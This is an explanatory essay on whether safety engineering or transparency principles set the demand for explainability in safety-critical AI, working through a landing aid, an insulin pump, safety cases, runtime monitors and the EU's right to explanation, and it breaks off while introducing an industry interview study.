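# Do Safety Requirements or Transparency Principles Set the Demand for Explainability in Safety-Critical AI?

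## What it means for safety or transparency to drive a demand for explanation

Explainability is the capability of an AI system to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results. Aviation authorities, car makers and legislators increasingly ask for it in safety-critical systems, those whose failure can injure or kill people, but they disagree on why. Some derive the demand from safety engineering, because somebody has to understand the system to prevent a particular accident. Others derive it from transparency, the general principle that people should be able to know how the systems around them work. Both lines of reasoning often lead to the same explanation, so it can be hard to tell which one the demand comes from.

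A landing aid for small aircraft illustrates the problem. The Swiss company Daedalean built its Visual Landing System around a single forward-looking camera and studied it together with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). One neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images, finds the runway in the picture. Another measures the runway's geometry in a close-up crop. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and how far it is from the correct descent path, and a display shows the pilot the result. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and the test flights in Florida. Work on such systems continues, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) lists several that run from runway detection through to guidance.

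At least five people might want an explanation from this system. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to trust the guidance. Daedalean's prototype display shows a magnified view of the runway with the corners the system has detected. The guidance is good if these match the real corners. An engineer at the company has weeks to work out why the network errs on some approaches and not on others. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred parts of the images to see which parts the output depended on. Blurring the runway nearly always raised the error far more than blurring the background, as one would hope. On one approach at Buochs in Switzerland, though, the output depended less on the runway's corners and more on the surroundings as the aircraft came closer.

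A certifier decides for an authority whether the system may fly. The certifier did not build the system and needs evidence that it will work correctly on runways where nobody tested it. An accident investigator needs a record of the system's inputs and outputs. On one of the Florida flights, the guidance was slightly off because a runway database contained wrong entries. An investigator who had only an explanation of the neural network, however good, would have looked for the fault in the wrong component.

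The passenger can't act on any of this during the landing, but can reasonably want to know that AI is in use and who is accountable for it. Eding Yi, writing about air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), calls for clear rules on who bears the risk and who is responsible when automated decisions cause harm.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses Daedalean's system as a worked example in its guidance on machine learning. EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* lists four groups that need explanations: those who develop a system, those who approve it, those who work with it in operation and those who afterwards analyse what it did. The pilot gets operational explainability, and the other groups get development and post-operational explainability. Passengers are not on the list. Whether that is an oversight depends on whether one thinks the demand comes from safety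 or transparency, since a passenger cannot prevent an accident but may still claim a right to know.

### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Writers on AI use "transparency", "explainability" and "explanation" loosely. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, follow a workshop of the US medical regulator in treating explainability as one part of transparency, which is the clearest usage available. Transparency means being open about the use of AI, how its makers built the system, what its limits are and how it reaches its results. Explainability covers only how the system reaches its results, and it requires that the recipient can understand the information. An explanation is one piece of such information, given to one recipient at one time.

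Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow a model's workings from input to output. Jia and colleagues regard it as a necessary part of explainability. Daedalean's display casts a little doubt on that claim. Conventional software computes the guidance from the runway geometry, so a pilot who sees the runway's corners in the right place knows that the guidance is about right without following the network's workings.

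Conversely, a system can be transparent without being explainable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained their own network to locate runway corners. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers, for a total of nearly 100,000 numbers per image. The researchers could read all of these numbers but could not tell from them whether the network was responding to runway markings, weather or the texture of the fields. A manufacturer could publish all the numbers, the training data and the code, and a certifier would still not know why the network put a corner where it did.

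### From hazard to certificate

Safety engineers begin with hazards, which are system states that could lead to harm. For the landing aid, one hazard is guidance that is wrong but looks right. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, so the worst outcomes must be the rarest. For large transport aircraft, Valentin and colleagues give the target as no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours.

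Hazard analysis is the systematic search for such states and their causes. Balduzzi and colleagues examined what would happen if each function of the landing aid failed. If the system only advises, in daylight and clear weather, and gives wrong guidance without flagging it, they expect the pilot to notice by looking outside. They class this failure as Major because it greatly reduces safety margins and adds to the crew's workload. If the system lands the aircraft by itself, the same unflagged error can cause a crash, so they class it as Catastrophic. When the system does flag the error, the failure is Minor in either use. These classes involve judgement, and for the same advisory use EASA assumes failures up to Hazardous, one step worse than Major.

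The engineer uses the hazards to derive safety requirements, which control the risk by making a hazard less likely or its consequences milder. For example, the landing aid could be required to withdraw its guidance whenever the camera image looks unlike the images it was trained on. A component that does this is called a runtime monitor. It checks inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response.

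The assurance level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. This grade is based on how severe a failure would be, and it sets how rigorous the development work must be. In aviation, level A is the strictest. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned the guidance function level C when it advises a pilot and level A when it lands the aircraft alone, even though the network could be identical in both cases.

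All of this work can end in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this change as part of a move away from prescriptive rules to an approach in which the regulator sets goals and the developer works out how to meet them. The paper also reports critics' complaint that there is a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work. Under the goal-based approach, a developer may offer explanations as evidence, but the idea of a safety case does not require them.

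Certification is formal approval by an authority or an independent body that a system meets the applicable requirements. It too can allow some choice in how to show compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the system safety rule for large aircraft, describes acceptable ways to show compliance and states that they are not the only ones.

### What learned models disturb

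The sequence depends on someone having written down how the system should behave. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, developers break requirements into smaller ones, write code for them, and document which code serves which requirement. A reviewer can then trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves.

A reviewer has nothing comparable to ask about in a neural network. An engineer can require the network to find runway corners to within a given error, but it learns this behaviour from data, and no individual weight implements an individual requirement. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the objectives of DO-178C with what a learned component can supply. In their comparison, an analysis of the network's performance replaces the report that traces ordinary source code to low-level requirements.

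Valentin and colleagues observe that, in practice, assurance then often consists only of testing on images held back from training, although DO-178C treats testing as only part of verification. They worry that the test score may not distinguish a network that has learned what a runway looks like from one that relies on an incidental feature of the training images, such as haze or colour grading.

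Explanation is one possible way to close that gap. Jia and colleagues argue that when nobody can fully state the requirements in advance, an explanation can let an expert check the model directly. In their example, a model advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation, and a clinician can assess whether its predictions rest on valid clinical factors. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but insufficient by themselves. The other possibility is learning assurance, EASA's term for planned evidence that the data were suitable, that the developers found and corrected errors in training, and that the model works on inputs it has not seen. Much of that evidence does not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning.

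### Kinds of explanation method

Inherently interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs, are simple enough to read. The model is its own explanation, so faithfulness (the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed) is not in question. Jia and colleagues caution that size can make such models unreadable in practice, as with a tree that has thousands of branches.

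Most of the other methods explain an already trained model that nobody can interpret directly. Feature-importance methods score each input by its influence on the output. For images, the scores form a saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which regions mattered. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that a highlighted region does not show whether the model used the shape of an object there or its texture.

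Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. An example for the landing aid is that the system would have accepted this image if there had been no shadow across the threshold. That is little information, but it may be enough for somebody who wants to contest a decision or get a different one.

Concept-based methods are meant to break a decision down into ideas a person already has, such as "striped" or "square-shaped". They address the complaint about saliency maps, at least where the model's internal features correspond to human concepts.

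Mechanistic methods break down the network's exact computations. Valentin and colleagues decomposed their network's internal numbers into recurring patterns and sorted these into runway structure and incidental appearance. The final layer put almost all its weight on runway structure. They present this as a test of one condition that a trustworthy network should meet, and they consider a complete account of the network out of reach at present.

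### Origin, content, level and force

Safety or transparency can "drive" a demand for explanation in four senses. Either can be the reason somebody raised the demand (its origin), or can determine what is required and on whose behalf (its content), how much is required (its level), or what happens if nobody meets the demand (its force). Each sense calls for different evidence.

| | Evidence that safety drives it | Evidence that transparency drives it |
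|---|---|---|
| Origin | The demand first appears in a hazard analysis or after an accident | It first appears in a law, an ethics code or a claimed right to know, with no hazard named |
| Content | It covers the causes of identified hazards and serves people who can act on them | It covers the same items for every system of a kind, and reaches people who can only be affected |
| Level | It rises with the severity of failure and falls when another safeguard takes over the risk | It stays constant across severities, or follows what is at stake for a person's rights |
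| Force | Without the explanation the safety case fails and the authority withholds approval | A regulator or court can impose a penalty even if the system is demonstrably safe |

The answer for a single demand can differ from row to row. A legislature might require explanations of all high-risk AI on principle, with hazard analysis determining what a pilot sees and the assurance level determining how thoroughly the manufacturer must prove that the display works. Arguing over whether safety or transparency drives the demand as a whole would then be a waste of time.

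A demand's force also changes while a rule is being written, and the demand can be detailed for years before anyone can refuse a certificate over it. EASA's 2024 document is guidance, written ahead of binding requirements. The agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and the proposal was still awaiting responses to public comments in September 2026, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

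Where the rows give no clear answer, it helps to ask whether a manufacturer could offer something other than an explanation. Suppose an independent sensor made it practically impossible for wrong guidance to go unflagged. If the authority then stopped requiring an explanation of the guidance, safety was probably driving the demand; if not, something else was probably involved. This test is not conclusive, because a written standard can remain in force after the hazard that prompted it is gone.

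There are three competing positions on what drives the demand for explanation. On the safety view, hazard analysis and certification determine what must be explained, to whom and how well. Habli and colleagues hold that the explainability of an AI's outputs matters for safety only when it is tied to requirements derived from hazards. On the transparency view, general principles and laws determine what must be explained, and people who use, oversee or are affected by a system are owed an explanation whatever the hazard analysis finds. The third position is that testing, system design and runtime monitors can assure safety largely without explanations, so safety creates much less demand for them than the other two positions imply.

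## The case that hazard analysis sets explanation needs

Engineers at the University of York, among them Ibrahim Habli, John McDermid, Yan Jia and Rhys Ward, worked out most of the detail of the safety view. Simon Burton, a safety researcher at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, has published with Habli and McDermid. They treat an explanation as a way to control a risk, much like a guard rail. Engineers put guard rails where people could fall and choose the height based on who might fall and how far. The hazard determines the details of an explanation in the same way, including when it has to arrive.

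AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine-learning components, contains a strict version of this rule. In a passage quoted in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), interpretability is a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but developers should make it a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome. The university also ties its advice on explainability to particular assurance objectives.

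This reasoning produces an explanation need, which is a statement of who must be able to understand what, by when, and for what purpose. An example is "The nurse must be able to tell within five minutes that the pump has stopped responding, so they can adjust the dose by hand." A requirement that the pump "must be explainable" doesn't qualify, because it specifies no person, deadline or purpose.

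### Deriving an explanation need

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage process for building a safety case. One of its examples, an autonomous insulin pump in a busy intensive care unit, shows how explanation needs come up during the process, even though no stage is devoted to explanation. The clinical details below that go beyond the guidance are illustrative.

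The derivation starts with a hazardous scenario, which Hawkins and colleagues describe by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, the pump is monitoring a patient's blood sugar, the level rises, and the pump leaves the infusion rate unchanged. To find such scenarios, analysts go through each decision the system can take and compare the true state of the world with what the system registers. They leave what the system registers out of the description of the hazard because it is only a possible cause. The patient comes to the same harm whether the pump missed the rise or registered it and did nothing, but the engineer repairing the pump needs to know which happened.

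The analysts then ask how the pump arrives at the unsafe action. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces the path from a cause to a failure. For example, a gap in the training data leaves the model with an insufficiency, such as poor performance on unusual cases. Certain inputs expose the insufficiency and produce an error, which leads to an unsafe action only if later checks fail to catch it. If the pump's makers trained it on few patients taking steroids, which raise blood sugar, it may underestimate how fast a steroid patient's level will climb. The makers could collect more data, add a check that compares each dose with the measured level, or rely on a nurse to notice the error.

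Safety requirements are meant to break this chain. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to start with requirements on behaviour visible from outside the system, and only later divide them among components, level by level. For the pump, a starting requirement might be to increase the infusion or alert a nurse within ten minutes of a sustained rise. Hawkins and colleagues themselves suggest requiring that the pump's alarms not unnecessarily distract nurses from their other tasks. A nurse with eight pumps that each explained every dose would soon stop reading the explanations, so hazard analysis can also limit how much a system explains.

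If a requirement relies on a person to intervene, engineers have to establish that the person can. Hawkins and colleagues list several reasons why they might not be able to. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them, they lose skills they seldom practise, and it can be unclear whether they or the machine are in charge. People may also be too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite driving experiments in which people took around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. A nurse at the bedside has minutes to act, knows how to change the dose and has the authority to do it, whereas a sedated patient can do nothing and the manufacturer can act only afterwards. If nobody can intervene, the engineers have to find a technical safeguard or restrict how the system is used.

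The information a nurse needs depends on the actions the nurse can take. A working group in Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, defines an explanation as something that makes a representative member of a target group understand the matter in question. Their example is a satnav that routes a driver off the motorway and back on one exit later. An engineer can understand this from the log of traffic messages, but the average driver needs an accident symbol on the map. Likewise, the nurse doesn't need the composition of the training data at the bedside, but does need to see that blood sugar is rising and that the pump isn't responding, early enough to adjust the dose before the patient comes to harm.

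The nurse may also need to know why the pump is doing what it is doing. If the pump is holding the rate because the last increase has yet to take effect, a nurse who doesn't know this may give more insulin and send the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Hawkins and colleagues call this an unsafe override, in which the system is behaving safely but the operator doesn't understand what it is doing or why, and makes things worse by taking over. In this case, the need to explain the system's reasons, and not just its current state, follows from a hazard.

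Finally, somebody has to verify the explanation. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward asks whether explanations suit their recipients and are faithful to the model's workings. The hazard adds a stricter test. If the requirement is that a nurse corrects the dose within ten minutes, the evidence has to show how many nurses do so when they face a failing pump in realistic conditions, not just that they like the display.

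### Ward and Habli's pattern

Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020) turned this kind of reasoning into a reusable argument for safety cases. The argument's top claim, as *Ethical Assurance* reproduces it, is that the model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its intended context. The developer must first ask why the project needs interpretability, then fill in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context (a time, a setting and an audience).

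"Sufficiently interpretable" has no meaning until the developer specifies for whom and for what purpose. The same pump could be interpretable enough for a nurse who has five minutes but not for an investigator who has to find out why the model went wrong, even with five months to do it.

Ward's *Interpretability techniques* gives a procedure for turning a requirement into an explanation. Developers define what interpretability has to achieve, choose a suitable type, implement a technique, present the result in a form the audience can use, and evaluate it. One of Ward's examples is a requirement to explain individual decisions so that people can identify the cause of an accident. This calls for a method that picks out the inputs that mattered to one decision. An engineer who wants to improve the whole model would usually need an account of its general logic instead.

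The steps of the derivation correspond roughly to these parts of SACE and of the pattern:

| Step | SACE | Ward and Habli's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Stage 2: hazardous scenarios | Why the project needs interpretability |
| Unsafe action | Stage 2: analysis of decisions; Stage 6: hazardous failures of the design | Why the project needs interpretability |
| Safety requirement | Stages 3 and 4: definition of safe operation, then detailed requirements | What interpretability has to achieve |
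| Who can intervene | Stage 7: handover to an operator | Audience |
| What that person must know, and by when | Stage 7: unsafe override and handover time | Kind of interpretability, time and setting |
| Verification | Stage 8: tests or formal proofs for each requirement | Evidence that the model is "sufficiently" interpretable |

### What the certifier needs

A certifier intervenes earlier than a nurse at a running pump, by keeping an unsafe system out of service. Markus Borg, of the Swedish research institute RISE, focused on the certifier in "Explainability First!", a short paper in Greenyer and colleagues' collection. Borg argues that a company must do a great deal of work on evidence to obtain a safety certificate, and that the usual evidence does not work for a neural network.

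Borg explains that car engineers assess how probable, acceptable and controllable each hazard is, and link every resulting safety requirement to the software or hardware that implements it and to the tests that check it. As with aircraft software, an assessor can't follow that link once it reaches a neural network. Borg asks how far the link should go: to the code that calls the machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights, or particular examples in the training data. He suspects assessors might need several of these.

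Burton's causal model suggests tracing an error back to a cause that somebody can remove or control. Suppose a car's pedestrian detector reports people who aren't there because of a spurious correlation in its training images. An engineer can change the images, so tracing the error to them is useful, but a list of weights would probably help nobody. In Burton's sample analysis of such a detector, each kind of error has its own causes and countermeasures. The entry closest to explanation, a measure of how well the network separates concepts, is listed only for spurious correlations. Where the detector misses pedestrians because it generalises poorly, the countermeasures are a more balanced training set and a comparison with data from other sensors.

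Burton also states the safety argument formally. Whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions about the operating conditions, the system's output must satisfy certain guarantees. Nobody can check every possible input, so engineers measure a failure rate λ, the share of inputs satisfying the assumptions for which the output breaks the guarantees. They require 1 − λ to exceed a set threshold.

A test sample never matches real operation perfectly, so a low measured λ is weak evidence on its own. Engineers add evidence about specific model weaknesses and about diagnostic coverage, the share of each kind of error that checks catch during operation. Burton includes heat maps and similar explanation methods in this supporting evidence. He warns that they may not directly measure anything that leads to failures, although they can raise confidence in other analyses. He also counts a lack of explainability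 as an aggravating factor, because it can limit the checks and the search for causes.

Borg seems to ask for more than this. He wrote that engineers would have to find ways to explain why a machine-learning system is safe before anyone could get it certified. But that is a broader task than explaining how the system's network reaches its results, and test results and sensor comparisons can contribute to it. Read this way, Borg agrees with Burton and with Jia and colleagues that explanation methods are only part of the evidence. If Borg meant that assessors must understand the network itself, his argument doesn't support that, because the broken link shows that evidence is missing, and looking inside the network is only one way to supply it.

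### A worked example

The following example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. The landing aid gives wrong guidance on a share e of landings. A runtime monitor catches a share m of the wrong guidance, and the pilot catches a share h of it in time. If any wrong guidance that gets past both of them causes an accident, then

risk per landing = e(1 − m)(1 − h)

Suppose the target is a risk of at most 10⁻⁷, or one accident in ten million landings. The aid gives wrong guidance once in 10,000 landings (e = 10⁻⁴) and the monitor catches 99% of it (m = 0.99). That leaves a risk of 10⁻⁶, ten times the target, so the pilot must catch at least 90% of the wrong guidance that the monitor misses. The explanation need is therefore for the pilot to recognise this guidance early enough to break off the approach. If pilots already catch 70% of it by looking out of the window, the display has to raise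 that to 90%.

Now suppose a better monitor catches 99.9%. The remaining risk is 10⁻⁷, which meets the target even if the pilot catches nothing, and this explanation need disappears. Between these two cases the need shrinks gradually:

| Share the monitor catches | Risk without the pilot | Share the pilot must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10⁻⁶ | 90% |
| 99.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 80% |
| 99.8% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 50% |
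| 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ | 0% |

A pilot who catches 70% unaided therefore needs no help from a display once the monitor reaches 99.8%.

Multiplying the terms assumes that the monitor and the pilot fail independently, so that the pilot is as good at catching the errors the monitor misses as at catching errors in general. Low sun could break this assumption by washing out the camera image and dazzling the pilot at the same time. If the pilot catches 90% of all wrong guidance but only half of what the monitor misses, the risk with the 99% monitor is 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the target. In the worst case, the pilot misses everything the monitor misses, and the risk is 10⁻⁶, the same as with no pilot, even though the pilot still catches 90% of all wrong guidance.

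The explanation can also share the fault. A display of the detected runway corners can't reveal a database error like the one on the Florida flight, because the corners would still look right. Hawkins and colleagues similarly say that a backup has to differ from the component it backs up, because identical components have the same weaknesses. They want runtime monitors to be independent of the components they watch, but allow both to use the same inputs. In the low-sun case, sharing a camera could be enough to make the monitor fail.

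Demonstrating that a monitor catches 99.9% of errors is also much harder than demonstrating 99%. If it catches every one of n errors in a representative test, the maker can be about 95% confident that it misses at most 3/n of all errors. The maker would therefore need about 300 errors without a miss to support 99%, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. At one error per 10,000 landings, collecting 3,000 errors in ordinary flying would take 30 million landings. The maker would have to provoke errors in simulation instead, and then justify the claim that the simulation represents real approaches.

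A better monitor also does not prevent unsafe overrides. Suppose pilots reject correct guidance once in 1,000 landings, and one such override in 10,000 ends in an accident. That adds another 10⁻⁷ accidents per landing, which is the entire target. The pilot may then need help recognising correct guidance, even though the monitor has dealt with the wrong guidance. The calculation removes the need for explanations for only one hazard at a time, so the 99.9% monitor does not show that the cockpit needs no explanations.

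### What the view predicts

If hazards determine explanation needs, those needs should vary with the hazard, even for the same network. When the landing aid only advises, the pilot needs to recognise wrong guidance, but an explanation is less useful to the pilot if the aircraft lands itself and leaves no time to take over. A more severe hazard can thus mean less explanation for the operator. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* draws a similar contrast between a project that may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons and one that cannot tolerate any accident and so prioritises predicting what the model will do.

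The view also implies that developers can trade explanations against other protections. Hawkins and colleagues describe an automated car that encounters emergency roadworks. It could keep driving itself at a lower speed, or continue at normal speed but only keep to its lane and hand everything else to the driver. Slowing down requires little from the driver, but the handover creates an urgent need for explanation because the driver has to know which tasks the car has stopped doing. Both strategies might be acceptably safe, and a manufacturer that found the explanation too difficult could choose the lower speed.

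Such trades have limits. Burton points out that for some errors, such as pedestrians the detector misses, there may be no effective check during operation, so the developer has to do more at the design stage. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the failure analysis whenever a design change reduces one risk, in case the change has introduced another. For example, a stricter monitor on the landing aid might reject more good guidance and leave pilots to land without it more often.

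The most contentious prediction is that an explanation isn't needed when nobody can act on it. In one of the hazardous scenarios in SACE, an automated car enters a roundabout as a cyclist approaches from the right. If the driver needs anywhere near 35 seconds to regain control of the steering, a message about why the car is pulling out can't save the cyclist. The engineers who will correct the fault still need an explanation, as do the investigators if there is a crash. The driver and the cyclist may well want one too, but they don't need it according to the hazard analysis.

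### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to deriving explanation needs from hazard analysis is that it covers only the harms analysts think to list, so an unlisted hazard produces no explanation need. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that traditional safety cases depend on complete evidence, meaning that developers have analysed every hazard. That claim is hard to defend for AI systems whose capabilities are discovered only after training and whose behaviour can change with an update from an outside supplier. Lee and colleagues are mainly concerned with generative AI and AI agents. A runway detector with fixed weights and a single task is closer to the systems for which engineers invented safety cases, but it can also fail on unforeseen inputs.

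Holders of the safety view accept part of this. Hawkins and colleagues concede that when a system operates outside the conditions it was designed for, analysts can examine only what they can imagine. To help analysts imagine more, they suggest going through a design with a list of prompts, asking of each output what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or something else in its place. For autonomous systems they suggest adding the prompt "erroneous but credible", which fits the landing aid's most dangerous failure, guidance that is wrong but looks right. They also expect analysts to assume that unforeseen events will occur and to require a design that tolerates them, for instance by using different kinds of sensor.

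The stronger reply is that the analysis is iterative. Burton's cycle consists of finding failures in testing, tracing them to their causes and changing the system. Lee and colleagues propose continually updating the safety case with results from testing and operational monitoring. A hazard missing from the first list can then be added to a later one, along with any explanation need that follows from it. However, SACE covers only the work before deployment, so this reply depends on the operator collecting field data and on somebody feeding it back into the analysis. Field data may also come too late for rare and catastrophic failures, because the first evidence of one may be a crash.

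To add an unlisted hazard to the list after a failure in the field, an investigator has to work out why the system failed, and may need records or explanations that are available only if the maker built them in beforehand. The maker couldn't have derived this need from the particular hazard, since nobody knew about it. The risk that an unknown fault will recur because nobody can diagnose it seems to be a hazard too, but it applies to every system that might fail in an unexpected way. It therefore supports a general requirement to make failures possible to diagnose, whereas the York rule requires a clear link between each demand for interpretability and a safety outcome.

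Iteration doesn't help with harms that fall outside the analysis. *Ethical Assurance* criticises Ward and Habli's pattern for framing interpretability in terms of safety, which separates it from principles such as respect for autonomy and informed consent. For example, field data on accidents won't include a complaint from an air taxi passenger who wasn't told that AI was flying. The pattern could cover this complaint, because its first step is to ask why a project needs interpretability, and the reason doesn't have to be a hazard. Ward's list of reasons includes avoiding discrimination and allowing informed consent.

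## The case that transparency principles set explanation needs

On the transparency view, the need for explanation starts with complaints like the air taxi passenger's, which are valid even if the flight lands safely. Medicine already works this way. A surgeon has to tell a patient what an operation involves and why it is worth the risk, even if doing so doesn't affect the outcome.

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, borrow their principles from medical ethics. They consider a system's use ethically acceptable only if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. This standard gives the transparency view its best argument. People who share the streets with a robo-taxi can't judge whether to reject its deployment unless they know what risks it brings them and why somebody thought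 those risks worth taking. Whoever deploys it therefore owes them reasons, whether or not those reasons help prevent accidents.

Drivers don't explain themselves to the pedestrians they pass, but they can answer questions after a crash. If a neural network was driving, nobody can answer those questions unless its maker has kept records and found ways to interpret them. The demand for explanation is partly an attempt to preserve people's existing ability to get answers after a crash.

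Institutions need openness too, because they have to assign responsibility. Porter and colleagues imagine a fleet of robo-taxis that repeatedly fails to give way in certain places. Auditors would want to know who decided to include or change particular training data, and why. They could not learn this from an explanation of the network's output. Porter and colleagues therefore distinguish "machine transparency", about how the system works, from "assurance transparency", about the human decisions around it.

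*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* makes a more practical argument. When people can contest decisions and hold somebody accountable, the system can improve over time, and explanations help ensure that the right part of it changes. Holders of the safety view could accept this argument. The two positions differ on whether somebody owes people reasons even when this doesn't improve the system.

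Cheon (2025) describes a split between defenders of the transparency principle who value explanations because they increase users' trust and those who value them for the sake of human autonomy. Cheon adds that it remains unsettled whether the principle is a strict requirement or a recommendation, and who should get the explanation. The trust argument seems weaker, because a good safety record can earn trust without any explanation and a persuasive explanation can win trust for a bad system. When the goal is autonomy, a safety record can't replace an explanation.

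### The right to explanation

The best-known legal source of the demand is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Organisations that make such decisions must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

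Lawyers soon disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The regulation mentions such an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the binding articles required only a general account of how the system works, which a company could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

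The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the second reading in February 2025. A mobile phone company had turned down an Austrian customer after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that what amounts to a counterfactual explanation might be sufficient.

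There is a right to explanation, but it has little to do with aircraft. The landing aid processes images of runways and makes no decisions about particular people. A car's pedestrian detector does process images of people, but a decision to brake is very different from a decision to refuse someone credit.

The law nevertheless provides a model for deriving an explanation need without a hazard. *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, sets out six tasks. In the first, the developer chooses which explanations to prioritise by considering the domain, the use case and the impact on the individual. Later tasks cover the data, the design of the system and the training of the staff who will use it. The procedure resembles hazard analysis, except that it starts from a person affected by a decision instead of from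 an accident.

Data protection law may also have influenced engineering indirectly. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They attribute the rapid growth of research on explainable AI to the EU's right to explanation. However, they treat the right as settled when it wasn't in 2021, and they define it too broadly, as covering any model that directly affects people.

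They also offer no evidence that the law caused the growth, and the timing only partly fits that explanation. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model around one decision with a simple weighted sum, appeared in February 2016, two months before the EU adopted the GDPR. The US defence research agency DARPA announced an explainable-AI programme later that year. The law was probably one cause among several.

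Even if the demand for explanation began with a law about personal data, some of this research ended up serving engineers. Tambon and colleagues consider explanation methods very far from satisfying the right to explanation, and suggest judging them for now by how well they help developers find faults. One study they cite examined a network that detects charging posts for electric cars. When the network missed a post, saliency maps showed that it was responding to pedestrians in the background, so the engineers added training images that showed pedestrians but no post.

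### The EU guidelines and companies' own codes

The European Commission's independent expert group on AI, set up in June 2018, published its ethics guidelines nine months later (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group made transparency a requirement in its own right, alongside technical robustness and safety. According to the summary *AI Ethics Guidelines*, the transparency requirement is that developers should explain a system and its decisions in a manner suited to the person concerned. The group wanted explanations to reach even people affected only indirectly, because nobody can properly contest a decision without one. This demand for explanation clearly comes from transparency, since it applies whether or not there is a hazard.

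However, the experts wrote that the degree of explanation needed depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, which is close to how engineers set an assurance level. They also accepted that explaining a particular output is sometimes impossible, in which case developers might have to offer traceability, audits and openness about the system's capabilities instead. The experts thus partly accepted both the safety view and the view that systems can do without explanations.

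They had little force at first. In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the group turned them into a checklist that the European Commission describes as a tool for self-assessment. Binding requirements came only later, with the EU AI Act.

Companies were writing similar principles for themselves. In late 2018 a Finnish steering group on AI challenged businesses to draw up ethics guidelines. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the guidelines of 16 organisations, most of them Finnish. Fourteen included transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it. Only five included safety, and ten included transparency but not safety.

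Ten organisations also gave reasons for being transparent. Five wanted to build or keep users' trust, which is the weaker of the two justifications Cheon describes. Others mentioned security, scrutiny of the system, or helping people to distinguish an AI's decision from its recommendation. None mentioned preventing accidents, which is less surprising given that none made aircraft or cars. They were mainly consultancies and software firms, along with a bank, a retailer, two telecoms companies and two public agencies. Balasubramaniam and colleagues caution that published guidelines don't necessarily reflect what an organisation does.

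Balasubramaniam and colleagues show what an explanation need looks like when it comes from principles. In their template, somebody asks for an explanation of some aspect of a system, from a given explainer and in a given context. One of their examples is a user who wants an understandable explanation of the system's behaviour while using it. They adapted the template from a common format for software requirements, but dropped the ending, which states the value the feature should bring. The template also has no deadline.

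A nurse beside a failing insulin pump could fill in the template and still get the explanation too late. But the template does meet the transparency view's requirement that people can ask for an explanation without first showing what good it will do. The researchers later tried the template with practitioners, as they report in *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2023).

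### What industry gives as its reasons

Evidence from firms closer to safety-critical work is more mixed. In *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes for 45 to 60 minutes each. Data scientists were the largest group, and the others included safety engineers, certification engineers, managers and sales staff. About half of the interviewees worked in industrial automation, and five worked on autonomous vehicles.

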